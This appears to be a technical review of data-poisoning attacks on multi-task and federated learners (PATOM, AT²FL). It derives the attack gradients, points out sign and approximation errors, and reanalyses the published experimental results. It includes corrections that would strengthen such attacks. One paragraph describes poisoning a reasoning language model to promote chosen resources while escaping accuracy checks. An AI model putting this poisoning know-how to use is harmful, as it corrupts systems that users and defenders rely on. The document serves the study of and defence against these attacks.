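Let ε = y − wᵢ·x be the residual of a training point in task i. PATOM treats the definition of each residual as a constraint with its own multiplier α. The Lagrangian is the learner's objective plus the sum of α(y − wᵢ·x − ε) over all the points, clean and injected, and its derivatives are zero at the learner's solution. The derivative with respect to a residual gives

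α = 2ε/(nᵢ + pᵢ),

so each multiplier is just a scaled residual. Let sᵢ be the sum of αx over the points of task i, and let S be the matrix with these sums as its columns. The derivative with respect to the weights then gives W(λ₁I + λ₂Ω⁻¹) = S, where I is the identity matrix. Solving for the weights of task t gives

wₜ = Σᵢ Φᵢₜ sᵢ, where Φ = Ω(λ₁Ω + λ₂I)⁻¹.

Each task's weights are therefore a weighted sum of every task's data. The derivation follows the one Zhang and Yeung used to train the model, but adds the injected points.

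The attack gradient comes from this sum. If x is an injected point in task s with multiplier α, it contributes αΦₛₜx to the weights of task t. PATOM takes αΦₛₜ as the rate at which those weights change when x moves. The harm from a clean target point with features z and label y is (wₜ·z − y)², so its gradient with respect to x is

2(wₜ·z − y) αΦₛₜ z.

The formula moves the injected point along the target's clean points, giving the most weight to those the target model fits worst. Zhao and colleagues give a second formula for classification, with the squared hinge loss. They print this loss as (1 − yw·z)², without the usual rule that it is zero once yw·z exceeds 1. For labels of 1 and −1, this expression equals the squared error, so the two formulas give the same gradient.

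PATOM starts with injected points at random positions inside a ball around the origin and trains the learner on the clean and injected data together. It then samples a batch of clean points from the target tasks, because summing the gradient over all of them would be slow. For each sampled point, it moves every injected point a step along the gradient. If a step takes a point out of the ball, PATOM projects it onto the surface by shrinking it towards the origin. The labels never change. After the batch, PATOM retrains the learner to get new weights and a new Ω, then draws another batch.

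Zhao and colleagues scaled their data so that no clean point was further than 1 from the origin, and they used a step size of 100. The multipliers are small, so even this step size moves a point only a moderate distance. For example, if the learner has seven unrelated tasks, the attacked task has 300 clean points and 60 injected ones, the residuals of the injected point and the target point are both 0.5, and the target point is 1 from the origin, one update moves the injected point by about 0.35. A batch has hundreds of updates, so many injected points probably end up on the surface of the ball. In that case, an error in the gradient's length would do little damage, but an error in its direction could matter a lot.

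### The reach of an indirect attack

In an indirect attack, the injected point is in a different task from the target, so its gradient contains an off-diagonal entry of Φ. If that entry is zero, the gradient is zero and PATOM never moves the point. According to the formula, the size of the entry relative to the diagonal one determines how well the attacker can affect the target from the other task.

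In an example with two tasks, Ω = ½[[1, ρ], [ρ, 1]], where ρ is the correlation between the tasks, and λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1, the values Zhao and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Correlation ρ | Diagonal entry of Φ | Off-diagonal entry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.82 | 1.91 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 3.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 |
| 0 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 2.82 | −1.91 | −0.68 |

When the correlation between the two tasks is 0.8, a point injected into the other task moves the target's weights about two thirds as fast as the same point would in the target task. At 0.2, it moves them less than a seventh as fast. A negative correlation does not protect the target, because it only changes the sign of the gradient, and the attacker then moves the point in the opposite direction.

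For any penalties λ₁ and λ₂, the ratio is ρ/(1 + (λ₁/λ₂)(1 − ρ²)/2). If λ₁, the ordinary penalty on large weights, is zero, the ratio equals the correlation ρ. Raising λ₁ makes the ratio smaller. A defender can therefore weaken the link between tasks by relying more on this penalty, but then the tasks also help each other less.

### Multipliers that do not stay fixed

PATOM's formula is inexact because it treats α and Ω as constant when the injected point moves, but both change. The multiplier α is a scaled residual, and the residual y − wₛ·x depends on x. Biggio and colleagues differentiated the multipliers in their attack on support vector machines, so ignoring this dependence is not standard practice.

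One weight is enough to see the effect. The following calculation is not in Zhao and colleagues' paper. Let the penalty be w², and let there be one clean point and one injected point, both at (1, 1.5). If the injected point has feature x and keeps its label of 1.5, the learner chooses

w* = 1.5(1 + x)/(2 + x²),

which is 1 at x = 1. Its exact derivative there is −1/6. In PATOM's form, the weight is the sum of each point's feature times its residual, which is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. With the residuals fixed, the derivative is the injected point's residual, +1/2. The sign is wrong.

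Moving the injected point to the right gives it more leverage, which raises the weight. It also increases the model's prediction at the point while the label stays at 1.5, so the residual shrinks and the point raises the weight less. The second effect is stronger here, but PATOM's formula includes only the first.

The error shrinks as the penalty gets stronger. If the penalty is κw² and both points are still at (1, 1.5), the exact derivative is (κ − 2)/(κ + 2) times the one from the formula. The formula therefore gives the wrong sign for any κ below 2. At κ = 10 it is too large by half, and at κ = 98 it is within about 4 per cent. A strong penalty keeps the weights small, so the predictions stay near zero and the residuals barely change.

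Zhao and colleagues' penalties are stronger than a value of 0.1 suggests. The diagonal entries of Ω must add up to 1, so with seven unrelated tasks each is 1/7, and the penalty adds 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 to the learner's curvature in every direction. The robot-arm data have 21 features and no point further than 1 from the origin, so the curvature from the average squared error is at most about 0.1 when averaged over the features. In the one-weight example, a penalty that outweighed the data by this much would make the formula about 80 per cent right. But data are rarely spread evenly over the features, and strongly related tasks can reduce the 0.8 to about 0.2. The calculation shows that the formula can point the wrong way, but not how often that happened in the experiments, and it does not explain any of their results.

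A wrong direction does not always hurt the attacker. Suppose x may lie between −1 and 1 in the example, and harm is the loss on the clean point, (w* − 1.5)². Exact gradient ascent from x = 1 stays there, with a loss of 0.25. An attacker who follows PATOM's formula moves left, passes through a region where the loss is slightly lower, and ends at x = −1 with a loss of 2.25. If x must instead lie between 0.5 and 3, the exact gradient leads to x = 3 and a loss of 0.91, while the formula leads to x = 0.5 and a loss of 0.25. The formula can therefore get past a local maximum by accident, but it can also make the attack less harmful than the exact gradient would.

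### The exact gradient with Ω fixed

With several tasks, the attacker can correct for the multipliers by solving one linear system, as in the adjoint method. Let g contain the derivatives of the harm with respect to all the tasks' weights, and let gₜ be the part for task t. Let H be the Hessian of the learner's whole objective with Ω fixed, let v solve Hv = g, and let vₛ be the part of v for task s. For an injected point in task s with features x and error e = wₛ·x − y, the exact gradient is

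−(2/(nₛ + pₛ)) [(x·vₛ)wₛ + e vₛ].

PATOM's formula, summed over the target points, is

−(2/(nₛ + pₛ)) e Σₜ Φₛₜgₜ.

PATOM's formula differs in two ways. It leaves out the first term in the brackets, which is the effect of the moving point on its own residual. Without this term, an injected point that the model already fits perfectly (e = 0) never moves, even when moving it would do harm. PATOM also replaces the inverse of the Hessian H with Φ, the inverse of its penalty part alone, without the part from the data.

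The second difference affects how strongly an indirect attack can influence its target. A target task with its own informative data is less affected by changes that come from other tasks, but Φ does not depend on the data. The next table compares how strongly the target's weight responds to a small disturbance in the other task and to the same disturbance in its own. Each task has one feature, and the penalties are the same as before.

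| Correlation ρ | Ratio from Φ | Exact, mean squared feature 0.1 | Exact, mean squared feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each task has plenty of information, an indirect attacker has only a sixth of the direct attacker's influence per point, even at a correlation of 0.8. This fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation that indirect attacks on handwritten digits are weak because each task can learn a good classifier from its own data, with little help from the others. Correlations alone are therefore a poor guide to how exposed a learner is.

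The exact calculation would have been fast. The robot-arm learner has seven tasks, each with 21 features and a constant, so H has 154 rows, and a computer can solve a linear system of that size in a fraction of a second. H has 290 rows for the landmine learner, which has 29 tasks and nine features, and 1,290 for the handwritten digits, which have ten tasks and 128 features. PATOM retrains the whole model after every batch, and solving one more linear system of this size would add little to that computation.

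### A relationship matrix that does not stay fixed

Ω should not be held fixed when computing the attack gradient, because the attacker needs the derivative of the learner's weights, and a small change in Ω changes those weights. Zhao and colleagues justify fixing Ω by arguing that the learner's optimality is a constraint on the attacker in a bilevel program, so Ω can count as a constant at convergence. This would be correct if the attacker wanted the derivative of the learner's minimum objective, since a small permitted change in Ω at a minimum leaves the objective the same to first order.

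A two-feature example, not taken from the paper, shows how. Task 1 has two clean points, one with features (1, 0) and label 3, and the other with features (0, 1) and label 0. Task 2 has a clean point with features (1, 0) and label 0, and an injected point with features (0, 1) and label 3. Let λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 1. The learner chooses the weights (1, 0) for task 1 and (0, 1) for task 2. These weight vectors are at right angles, so the learned Ω is ½ on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, and the tasks are unrelated.

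When the attacker increases the injected point's second feature, the first weight of task 1 falls at a rate of 1/3. PATOM's formula gives no effect on task 1 when the point moves, because the off-diagonal entry of Φ is zero. The weight falls because the size of Ω is limited, so a larger weight in task 2 gives that task more of the fixed total on the diagonal and leaves less for task 1. The penalty divides by these shares, so it becomes stricter for task 1. An indirect attack can therefore affect a task that the learner currently treats as unrelated, and an attacker who relies on PATOM's formula would miss this effect.

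The matrix Ω can also change a great deal in practice. On the robot arm, one of Zhao and colleagues' attacks turned the correlation between the second and third tasks from −0.99 to 0.99. PATOM accounts for such changes afterwards by learning Ω again after each batch. But its gradient leaves out the attack's effect on Ω, so no individual step can be chosen to change Ω. In that sense, the flipped correlation was a side effect of an attack designed for a fixed Ω.

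The attacker can include Ω in the gradient by substituting Zhang and Yeung's exact formula for Ω into the learner's objective, which leaves only the weights as variables. The resulting problem is smooth as long as the weight matrix has full rank, so the attacker can differentiate its optimality conditions in the usual way. The Hessian is more complicated but has the same number of rows as before.

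### AT²FL and the federated learner

Sun and colleagues attack federated multi-task learning with an algorithm called AT²FL. It borrows the training method of Smith and colleagues, which uses dual variables, one number α for each training point. Given Ω, the dual variables determine all the weights. Each device needs to send only one vector, the sum of its training points weighted by their dual variables.

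In each round, every device picks a clean point at random, and an attacking device picks an injected point as well. The device changes the dual variable of each chosen point by an increment Δα that improves the dual objective as much as possible while everything else stays fixed. For squared error, and leaving aside the averaging within each node, this works out as

Δα = (y − w·x − α/2)/(½ + λ₁‖x‖²_M),

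where the last term measures the length of x using a matrix M that depends on Ω. The increment is zero when α is twice the residual. (Sun and colleagues print xᵀxα where w·x should be, although their own description of the step leads to w·x.) The server then updates the weights and Ω. Finally, each attacking device moves its injected points along the gradient and projects them onto a ball, much as PATOM does.

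AT²FL takes one small training step for each small attack step, whereas PATOM retrains the model fully between attack steps. This reduces communication, which is the main bottleneck in a federated system, but the early attack steps are based on weights the learner would not settle on.

For squared error, the gradient for a target point (z, y) on node t and an injected point on node s is

2(wₜ·z − y) Δα Ω(t, s) z.

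It has the same form as PATOM's, with the increment Δα in place of the multiplier and the entry Ω(t, s) in place of Φₛₜ. Neither replacement matches the learner that Sun and colleagues describe.

Their learner's penalty is λ₁tr(WΩW′) + λ₂‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Let column s of the matrix V be the sum that node s sends out. Setting the derivative with respect to the weights to zero gives 2W(λ₁Ω + λ₂I) = V, and so

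W = ½V(λ₁Ω + λ₂I)⁻¹.

The factor that links nodes s and t should therefore be an entry of this inverse matrix. Smith and colleagues use the inverse in deriving the training method, and Sun and colleagues also use it, up to a constant, to define M. The table compares the two factors for a few simple cases, with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 and without the factor of ½. In the chain, the penalty discourages differences between nodes 1 and 2 and between nodes 2 and 3.

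| Nodes | Ω(t, s) | Entry of the inverse |
|---|---|---|
| Two nodes, each pulled towards their average | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Two nodes pushed apart | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Chain of three, neighbours | −1 | 0.25 |
| Chain of three, the two ends | 0 | 0.125 |

With two nodes, the signs are always opposite unless the nodes are unlinked. A positive entry of Ω penalises similar weights here, so raising one node's weights lowers the other's. An indirect attacker who used Ω(t, s) as printed would move each point the wrong way. The last row shows a different error. The ends of the chain affect each other through the middle node, but Ω is zero for that pair, so the formula gives a gradient of zero.

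The mistake may be in the printed penalty rather than the attack. Smith and colleagues' experiments used a penalty containing Ω⁻¹, as in Zhang and Yeung's model. Sun and colleagues display their learned Ω as a correlation matrix, in which a high value means that two nodes are closely related. If Sun and colleagues also used the Ω⁻¹ penalty in their experiments, the correct factor would be close to PATOM's Φ. This factor would be roughly proportional to Ω when the λ₂ term dominates, so Ω(t, s) would then be a reasonable approximation. With λ₁ = λ₂, as in their experiments, and two tasks with a correlation of 0.8, the ratio of the factor's off-diagonal to diagonal entries would be 0.68 instead of 0.8.

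The classification formula also seems to have a sign error. The hinge loss falls as a point's score moves towards its label, so its derivative should have a minus sign, but Sun and colleagues print it without one. This error and the one in Ω(t, s) cancel in an indirect attack between two nodes, but not in a direct attack, where the factor is a diagonal entry and should be positive in both versions. Yet direct attacks did a lot of damage to their classifiers, which suggests that the code did not follow the printed formula exactly.

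The other replacement, Δα for α, is harder to explain as a misprint, because AT²FL already computes the increments and the formula is consistent with the rest of the algorithm. A point's influence on the weights depends on the whole dual variable, not on its latest change. The two are equal only when the variable starts at zero and has had one update. As training converges, the increments shrink to zero and so does the attack gradient, so the injected points stop moving whether or not they have reached a harmful position. Sun and colleagues report that AT²FL converges to a local optimum after a few iterations, but a flat curve is weak evidence of an optimum when the gradient shrinks to zero anyway.

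Their tests of the step size fit this concern. Across values from 0.01 to 1,000, larger steps made the attacks more damaging, until the effect levelled off. Very small gradients would produce this pattern, because they need a large step size to move the points at all. A correct gradient on a different scale would too.

AT²FL also requires the attacker to know more than the federated setting suggests. To move a point on one phone, the attacker needs the target phone's clean data, its current weights and an entry of Ω, which the server holds. Federated learning is designed partly to keep that data private. A more realistic attacker would have to use similar data from elsewhere, so the attack's success would again depend on how well it transfers from the substitute to the target.

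Both gradients could easily be checked by moving an injected point slightly, retraining the learner, and comparing the change in harm with the formula's prediction. A few dozen such comparisons would reveal a wrong sign or a missing term. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report this test. Instead, they compare their attacks with randomly chosen injected points. Their attacks usually do more harm, so the formulas give useful directions on average. An attack with the exact gradient might do more harm still. Until someone tries it, the published figures are best read as results for these particular algorithms.

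## How much damage each attack type has done in experiments

Direct attacks did much more harm than indirect ones in tests of PATOM (Zhao and colleagues, 2018) and AT²FL (Sun and colleagues, 2020). The evidence on hybrid attacks is weaker, because those attackers could usually reach only some of the targets.

### Robot arm, landmines and handwritten digits

Zhao and colleagues used the seven torque-prediction tasks from the robot-arm data and two classification data sets. The landmine data has 29 tasks, each of which is to tell mines from clutter in radar images of one minefield, with 89 to 138 examples per task. For handwritten digits, they set up ten tasks, each separating one digit from the other nine, with 300 images of that digit and 300 of other digits.

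Zhao and colleagues randomly split the tasks in each data set into targets and non-targets four times. Each split had four targets in the robot arm data, 15 in the landmine data and five in the digit data. The direct attacker poisoned the targets, and the indirect attacker poisoned all the other tasks. As a baseline, they also injected randomly chosen points into the same tasks.

Direct attacks raised the robot arm's average error by about half when the injected data equalled 30 per cent of the clean data. The error is the squared error divided by the variance of the true values, so a model that always predicted their mean would have an error of 1. Indirect attacks did less harm with the same amount of injected data, and had almost no effect on the digits.

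Both kinds of attack did clearly more harm than random points injected into the same tasks. In one split of the data, an optimised indirect attack also did more harm than random points injected into the target tasks, but in another split it did less. Depending on which tasks were the targets, an attacker who could only inject random points into them could therefore be as dangerous as one who optimised an attack without access to them.

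The comparison slightly favours the direct attacker on the robot arm, because the budget is a share of each task's clean data and the direct attacker has four tasks to the indirect attacker's three. With 300 clean points per task and a budget of 30 per cent, the direct attacker injects 360 points and the indirect attacker 270. The imbalance is smaller for the landmines, at 15 tasks to 14, and there is none for the digits. The indirect attack failed most completely on the digits, so the imbalance cannot explain the general result.

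On the digits, the classifiers did slightly better again once the attack budget passed 10 per cent. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the training loss, which the attacker maximises, and performance on test data. Sun and colleagues saw classification error fall slightly beyond a budget of 10 per cent and gave the same explanation. It is plausible, but the same curve could appear if the attacker's search worked poorly with many points. Plotting the training loss against the budget would distinguish the two explanations.

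PATOM converged in fewer than ten iterations on the robot-arm and landmine data. Several random starting points led to very similar values, so Zhao and colleagues used a single start in the rest of their experiments and treated the result as an estimate of the global maximum. The agreement suggests that the starting point matters little, but it is weaker evidence that the values are near the global maximum, because every run followed the same inexact gradient.

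### How the learned correlations changed

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues computed three attacks on the robot arm data and three on the landmine data, each with a 30 per cent budget, and compared the learned task correlations before and after each attack. The reversal of the correlation between the robot arm's second and third tasks, mentioned earlier, came from an attack that poisoned tasks 2 to 5.

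The poisoned tasks usually became strongly and positively correlated with each other, unlike the remaining tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the learner use this pattern as a warning, by looking for groups of strongly correlated tasks and having people check their data. If one task turned out to be malicious, people could next check the tasks most strongly correlated with it, which would save a lot of work.

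They did not test this defence, and many honest groups would trigger the warning because strong correlations are the reason for learning tasks together. A sudden change in a correlation would be better evidence, but to detect one the defender needs an earlier matrix learned from clean data, and new fake accounts have no earlier correlations to compare. In a federated system, the server holds Ω, but defenders cannot rely on inspecting the data behind it because, as Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues note, the server has no access to that data.

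Zhao and colleagues also propose a learner that would keep the helpful relationships between tasks and weaken the harmful ones, but they leave the method for future work.

### Clinics, phones and patients

Sun and colleagues tested five prediction problems. For the first, they divided about 19,500 endoscopic images among six simulated clinics, gave each clinic images of different diseases, and trained classifiers to recognise lesions. The second used phone data from 30 people, with a model for each person to distinguish sitting from other activities. The third used the same 29 landmine areas as before. The last two were predicting a total symptom score and a motor symptom score for each of 42 patients with Parkinson's disease.

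The targets were half of the nodes, chosen at random. The direct attacker poisoned the targets themselves, the indirect attacker poisoned the same number of other nodes, and the hybrid attacker poisoned the same number chosen at random from the whole network. Each attacking node received injected points equal to 20 per cent of its clean data. The table gives averages over ten runs, as percentage errors for the three classification problems and root-mean-squared errors for the Parkinson scores.

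| Data | No attack | Direct | Hybrid | Indirect | Random direct | Random hybrid | Random indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 6.9 | 28.6 | 16.2 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Human activity | 2.6 | 29.4 | 17.8 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Landmines | 5.7 | 13.6 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Parkinson, total | 6.3 | 44.9 | 22.0 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 11.1 | 6.6 |
| Parkinson, motor | 4.1 | 33.0 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 5.0 |

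The direct attack badly damaged the human-activity models, which were wrong 29.4 per cent of the time. By comparison, a classifier that got every case of sitting wrong and nothing else would be wrong only about 17 per cent of the time, if the six activities in the data are about equally common.

The effects of the indirect attacks are harder to distinguish from chance. On the endoscopic images, the error rose by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of either average. If we treat the attacked and unattacked runs as independent, the rise on human activity is about one standard error, and the rises on the total and motor Parkinson scores are about 1.6 and 2.1 standard errors. Only the landmine result, at about 3.6 standard errors, is clearly more than noise. Ten runs is a small sample, and comparing the same targets with and without the attack might show more clearly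 whether the attacks had an effect.

Sun and colleagues explain the landmine result by the high correlations between the targets and attacking nodes in that dataset. The correlations in the Parkinson data were lower. The raw figures fit this explanation only partly, because the indirect attack raised the motor-score error by 66 per cent and the landmine error by only 31 per cent. But the Parkinson models were also far more vulnerable to direct attacks. Relative to the direct attack, the indirect attack was most damaging on the landmine data, where it did 22 per cent as much damage, compared with 9 per cent on the motor score and between 2 and 4 per cent on the other three problems.

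The indirect attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been, because the printed AT²FL formula can give the wrong direction when the injected point and the target are on different nodes. They still did more harm than random indirect attacks on all five problems, so the directions were probably useful on average.

On both Parkinson scores, random points in the targets, and even random hybrid attacks, did more damage than the optimised indirect attack. On the endoscopic images, random points in the targets also did slightly more damage than the optimised indirect attack, but the gap was well within the noise. On the landmines, the optimised indirect attack did more damage than random points in the targets. For data like the Parkinson scores, careless or crude errors in a patient's own records are therefore a greater concern for a defender than an expert who can reach only other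 patients' records.

The direct attacks on the Parkinson data look far stronger than those on the robot arm. They multiplied the root-mean-squared error on the total score by about seven, or squared error by roughly fifty. On the robot arm, attacks with a larger budget raised squared error by only half. Weaker penalties may explain the difference, since they generally leave a learner more exposed. Sun and colleagues set both of their penalties to 0.001 on the Parkinson data, while Zhao and colleagues used 0.1 on the robot arm, although the two programs do not define the penalties in quite the same way.

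The scale of the injected points may also matter. Zhao and colleagues allowed no injected point to be larger than the largest clean one, but Sun and colleagues do not state the radius of the ball that confines theirs. Random points in the targets more than doubled both Parkinson errors, which suggests that single points had a lot of leverage. The size of the damage may therefore reflect these settings more than federated learning itself.

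### Why hybrid attacks came out in the middle

In the table, hybrid attacks do less damage than direct attacks and more than indirect ones, largely because of how Sun and colleagues chose the attacking nodes. The direct attacker poisoned every target, whereas the hybrid attacker's random draw included only half of the targets on average.

A simple model shows how much this could explain. It assumes that each poisoned target has as much error as it would in a direct attack, and each of the others as much as in an indirect attack. The average error under a hybrid attack would then be halfway between the direct and indirect figures. The next table compares this prediction with Sun and colleagues' measurements.

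| Data | Halfway, optimised | Hybrid, optimised | Halfway, random | Hybrid, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 18.0 | 16.2 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Human activity | 16.4 | 17.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Landmines | 10.5 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Parkinson, total | 26.4 | 22.0 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Parkinson, motor | 19.9 | 17.0 | 8.3 | 9.4 |

The optimised hybrid attacks all come within 17 per cent of the prediction, and four of the five fall below it. The random attacks follow the same pattern, even though they don't use AT²FL to choose their points. The model is rough, because a hybrid attacker also poisons fewer non-target nodes than an indirect attacker. Still, the results show no sign that poisoning targets and other nodes together does extra damage.

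Sun and colleagues could have checked this without running new attacks by reporting the errors of poisoned and unpoisoned targets separately. If the same poisoned targets had higher errors in a hybrid attack than in a direct attack, the extra nodes would be adding to the damage.

Zhao and colleagues used a similar design to test how quickly PATOM converges. With three of the robot arm's seven tasks as targets, they drew four attacking tasks at random for the hybrid attack. Such a draw includes all three targets only 11 per cent of the time. Their main comparison of damage omits hybrid attacks. Neither study therefore shows how much an attacker who already controls every target would gain by also poisoning other tasks.

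### Later tests of AT²FL

There is very little independent evidence on these algorithms. Sun and colleagues compared AT²FL only with random points, not with PATOM, even though both studies used the landmine data. Surveys have not filled this gap either. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues note that the vast majority of earlier surveys of attacks on federated learning included no experiments, so they could not compare the strength of different attacks.

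*Attack Strategies and Robustness Certification in Decentralized FMTL Systems* (Wang, 2025), a later master's thesis from the University of Zurich, tested seven attacks, including a version of AT²FL, on a system called ColNet. Each client in ColNet trains a neural network, shares its main layers with the other clients and keeps its final layers to itself. Clients with the same task average their shared layers. ColNet then combines the updates from different task groups in a way that reduces conflicts between them.

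ColNet has no task relationship matrix Ω, so the AT²FL formula, which needs an entry of Ω, cannot be used. In Wang's version, the attacking client shifts its training images slightly in the direction that most increases its own current loss, then trains on them with their original labels. This calculation leaves out both the loss on any other target and the effect of retraining, so it does not solve the bilevel problem. The procedure closely resembles adversarial training, a common defence against evasion that often slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

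Wang also had to weaken the attack because training broke down numerically with the original coefficients. Wang altered only the first eight batches of images, kept the changes small and clipped abnormal weights.

In one experiment, three clients classified pictures of animals and three classified pictures of vehicles, and Wang attacked one of the animal clients. The table gives the change in F1, which combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Sign flipping reverses the sign of the client's update before it is sent, and scaled boosting multiplies the update by five.

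| Attack on one animal client | Change in its F1 | Average change for the other animal clients |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flipping | −93% | +0.3% |
| Scaled boosting | −77% | −6.5% |
| Sign flipping | −13.5% | −9.0% |
| AT²FL, as adapted | −11.7% | +4.9% |

The adapted AT²FL did far less harm than giving the client wrong labels, and the other animal clients improved. Wang attributes this to the measures that kept training stable. It could also be partly chance, since the three animal clients' losses ranged from 0.651 to 0.851 before any attack. On a second data set, of celebrity faces, the attacked client's F1 fell by 7.4 per cent and its peers changed little.

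Wang calls AT²FL the most disruptive of the three attacks on model updates because, with the original coefficients, it halts training within a few rounds. The operator would notice this immediately. In the runs that finished, AT²FL lowered the attacked client's F1 by less than the other two attacks did.

The spread of damage in ColNet resembles the earlier results. Random label flipping, which changes only data, ruined the attacked client's model and left the others almost unaffected. Only attacks that altered the updates themselves spread damage to other clients with the same task, and Zhao and colleagues and Sun and colleagues do not let their attackers alter updates. Both kinds of attack barely affected clients with a different task.

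None of this confirms or refutes the figures Sun and colleagues published. A proper replication would need a linear learner with a task relationship matrix, the published gradient and the same data. Most of the data sets are public and the models are small, so the work would not be expensive.

### Attacks through neighbours in a graph

Researchers who attack graph data similarly distinguish between direct and indirect access. A graph consists of nodes joined by links, such as scientific papers joined by citations. A graph neural network classifies each node using that node's features and those of the nodes around it, so an attacker can change a node's predicted class by altering the node or its surroundings.

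*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, which changes links and features to make the model misclassify a chosen target node. Nettack can change the target node itself (a direct attack) or only other nodes (an influencer attack). According to the survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018), the changes must also look natural. For example, they must preserve the distribution of the number of links per node and avoid combining features that would not normally occur together.

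Zügner and colleagues found that direct attacks need fewer changes, but that indirect (influencer) attacks are also possible. Changing links affected the loss more than changing features did. These results come from the surrogate model that Nettack uses to compute its changes. Zügner and colleagues compared direct and indirect attacks by the number of changes needed, whereas the studies of linked tasks fixed the budget and compared the damage. Direct attacks were more effective on both measures.

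The agreement is less informative than it looks, however, because the attacks affect the target in different ways. In a graph, a neighbour's features are direct inputs to the target's prediction, so altering them can change that prediction even without retraining. In multi-task learning, the other tasks' data affect the target task only through the weights the learner fits.

Metattack, published in 2019, is closer to the bilevel account of poisoning. It treats the graph as the attacker's variable and differentiates through the training procedure to choose what to change. But it aims to lower accuracy across the whole graph, so it does not compare attackers who can reach a particular target with those who cannot.

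*Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) includes a control that the multi-task experiments lack. It presents BETA, an evasion attack that alters the readings of a limited number of sensors without altering the target itself. One baseline picks the same number of sensors at random. Another picks the neighbours with the most influence on the target, according to Nettack's score, and alters their readings with BETA's method. Comparing BETA with this second baseline shows how much BETA gains from its choice of sensors alone.

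The indirect attackers in Zhao and colleagues' experiments poisoned every task outside the target set, with a fixed budget for each. An indirect attacker free to divide a fixed total among tasks could put all its points into those most closely related to the target, and might then do more damage per injected point than the published averages suggest.

Indirect poisoning may also work better when tasks share a whole model. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) studies language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The attacker poisons training examples for one task to change the model's behaviour on another. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to promote particular learning resources. Both tasks came from organic chemistry, which made the attack easier. The poisoned model gave biased recommendations about organic chemistry but not about other subjects, such as physics or mathematics.

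The paper reports high success rates, but these are not comparable with the error rates reported by Zhao and colleagues or Sun and colleagues, because this attacker aims to produce one specific behaviour rather than to make the model worse. The poisoned models scored higher on standard benchmarks, so a defender who checked only for falling accuracy would miss the attack.

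## Approximations for learners that cannot be solved exactly

Computing the exact attack gradient requires that the learner reach a single, well-defined minimum and that its Hessian, H, be small enough to invert. Neural networks meet neither condition, so researchers who attack them replace part of the exact calculation with an approximation that takes less computation. Each approximation introduces its own error. Some errors change only the length of the gradient, but others can reverse its direction.

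### Why the exact calculation fails

A network can have many equally good solutions. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, a and b, and predicts abx. On the clean point (1, 1) its squared error is (ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. Adding a small squared penalty on the weights leaves only two solutions, one the negative of the other. Both make the same predictions, so it does not matter to the attacker which one the learner finds. In larger networks, different solutions can make different predictions on new data, and which one training reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. So even an attacker who knows the data and the training method may be unable to predict the result exactly.

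H may also have no inverse. In the tiny network without a penalty, when a = b = 1, raising a slightly and lowering b by the same amount hardly changes their product. The objective therefore has no curvature in that direction, and H is singular.

Training also usually stops before a network reaches a minimum, so the optimality condition behind the exact formula does not hold. For example, the one-weight learner from earlier has an optimal weight of 0.5 at x = 0, but if it starts from a weight of 0 and takes only two steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, it stops at 0.32. The attack gradient for this learner is 0.435, but the implicit formula gives 0.68 when applied at 0.32.

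Finally, H is too large. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) notes that the computation needed for an exact solution grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so ten times as many weights require a thousand times as much computation. Multiplying H by a single vector takes much less, about as much as computing an ordinary gradient, and does not require storing H, so most of the approximations use only such products.

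*Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo, 2023) studies learners whose training step is a contraction, meaning it brings any two sets of weights closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Training then reaches the same solution from every starting point, and the attack gradient always exists. If the learner's objective is smooth and strongly convex, gradient descent with a small enough step is a contraction. The tiny network's training step is not a contraction, because the network has two solutions and training that starts at either one stays there.

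### Differentiating a few steps of training

Unrolling replaces the learner's final solution with the outcome of a fixed number of training steps, which the attacker differentiates one by one. Let η be the step size, M the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂w∂x, and sₖ the derivative of the weight with respect to x after k steps. Differentiating one step of gradient descent gives

sₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηH)sₖ − ηM,

with s₀ = 0, because the starting weight does not depend on x.

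In the one-weight example at x = 0, H is 4 and M is 2. If η is 0.1, each step multiplies sₖ by 0.6 and subtracts 0.2, so sₖ = −0.5(1 − 0.6ᵏ). This is −0.2 after one step and −0.497 after ten, while the exact derivative is −0.5.

Convergence is much slower in directions where the objective is nearly flat. Suppose the learner has a second weight, u, which adds 0.02(u + x)² to its objective, and the attacker's harm rises by 1 for each unit of u. The curvature in u is 0.04, a hundredth of the curvature in w. The next table gives the attack gradient when training starts at the learner's solution, so all of the error comes from stopping the differentiation early.

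| Steps | Part from w | Part from u | Attack gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | −0.004 | 0.196 |
| 3 | 0.392 | −0.012 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.497 | −0.039 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 0.500 | −0.330 | 0.170 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | −0.982 | −0.482 |
| Exact | 0.500 | −1.000 | −0.500 |

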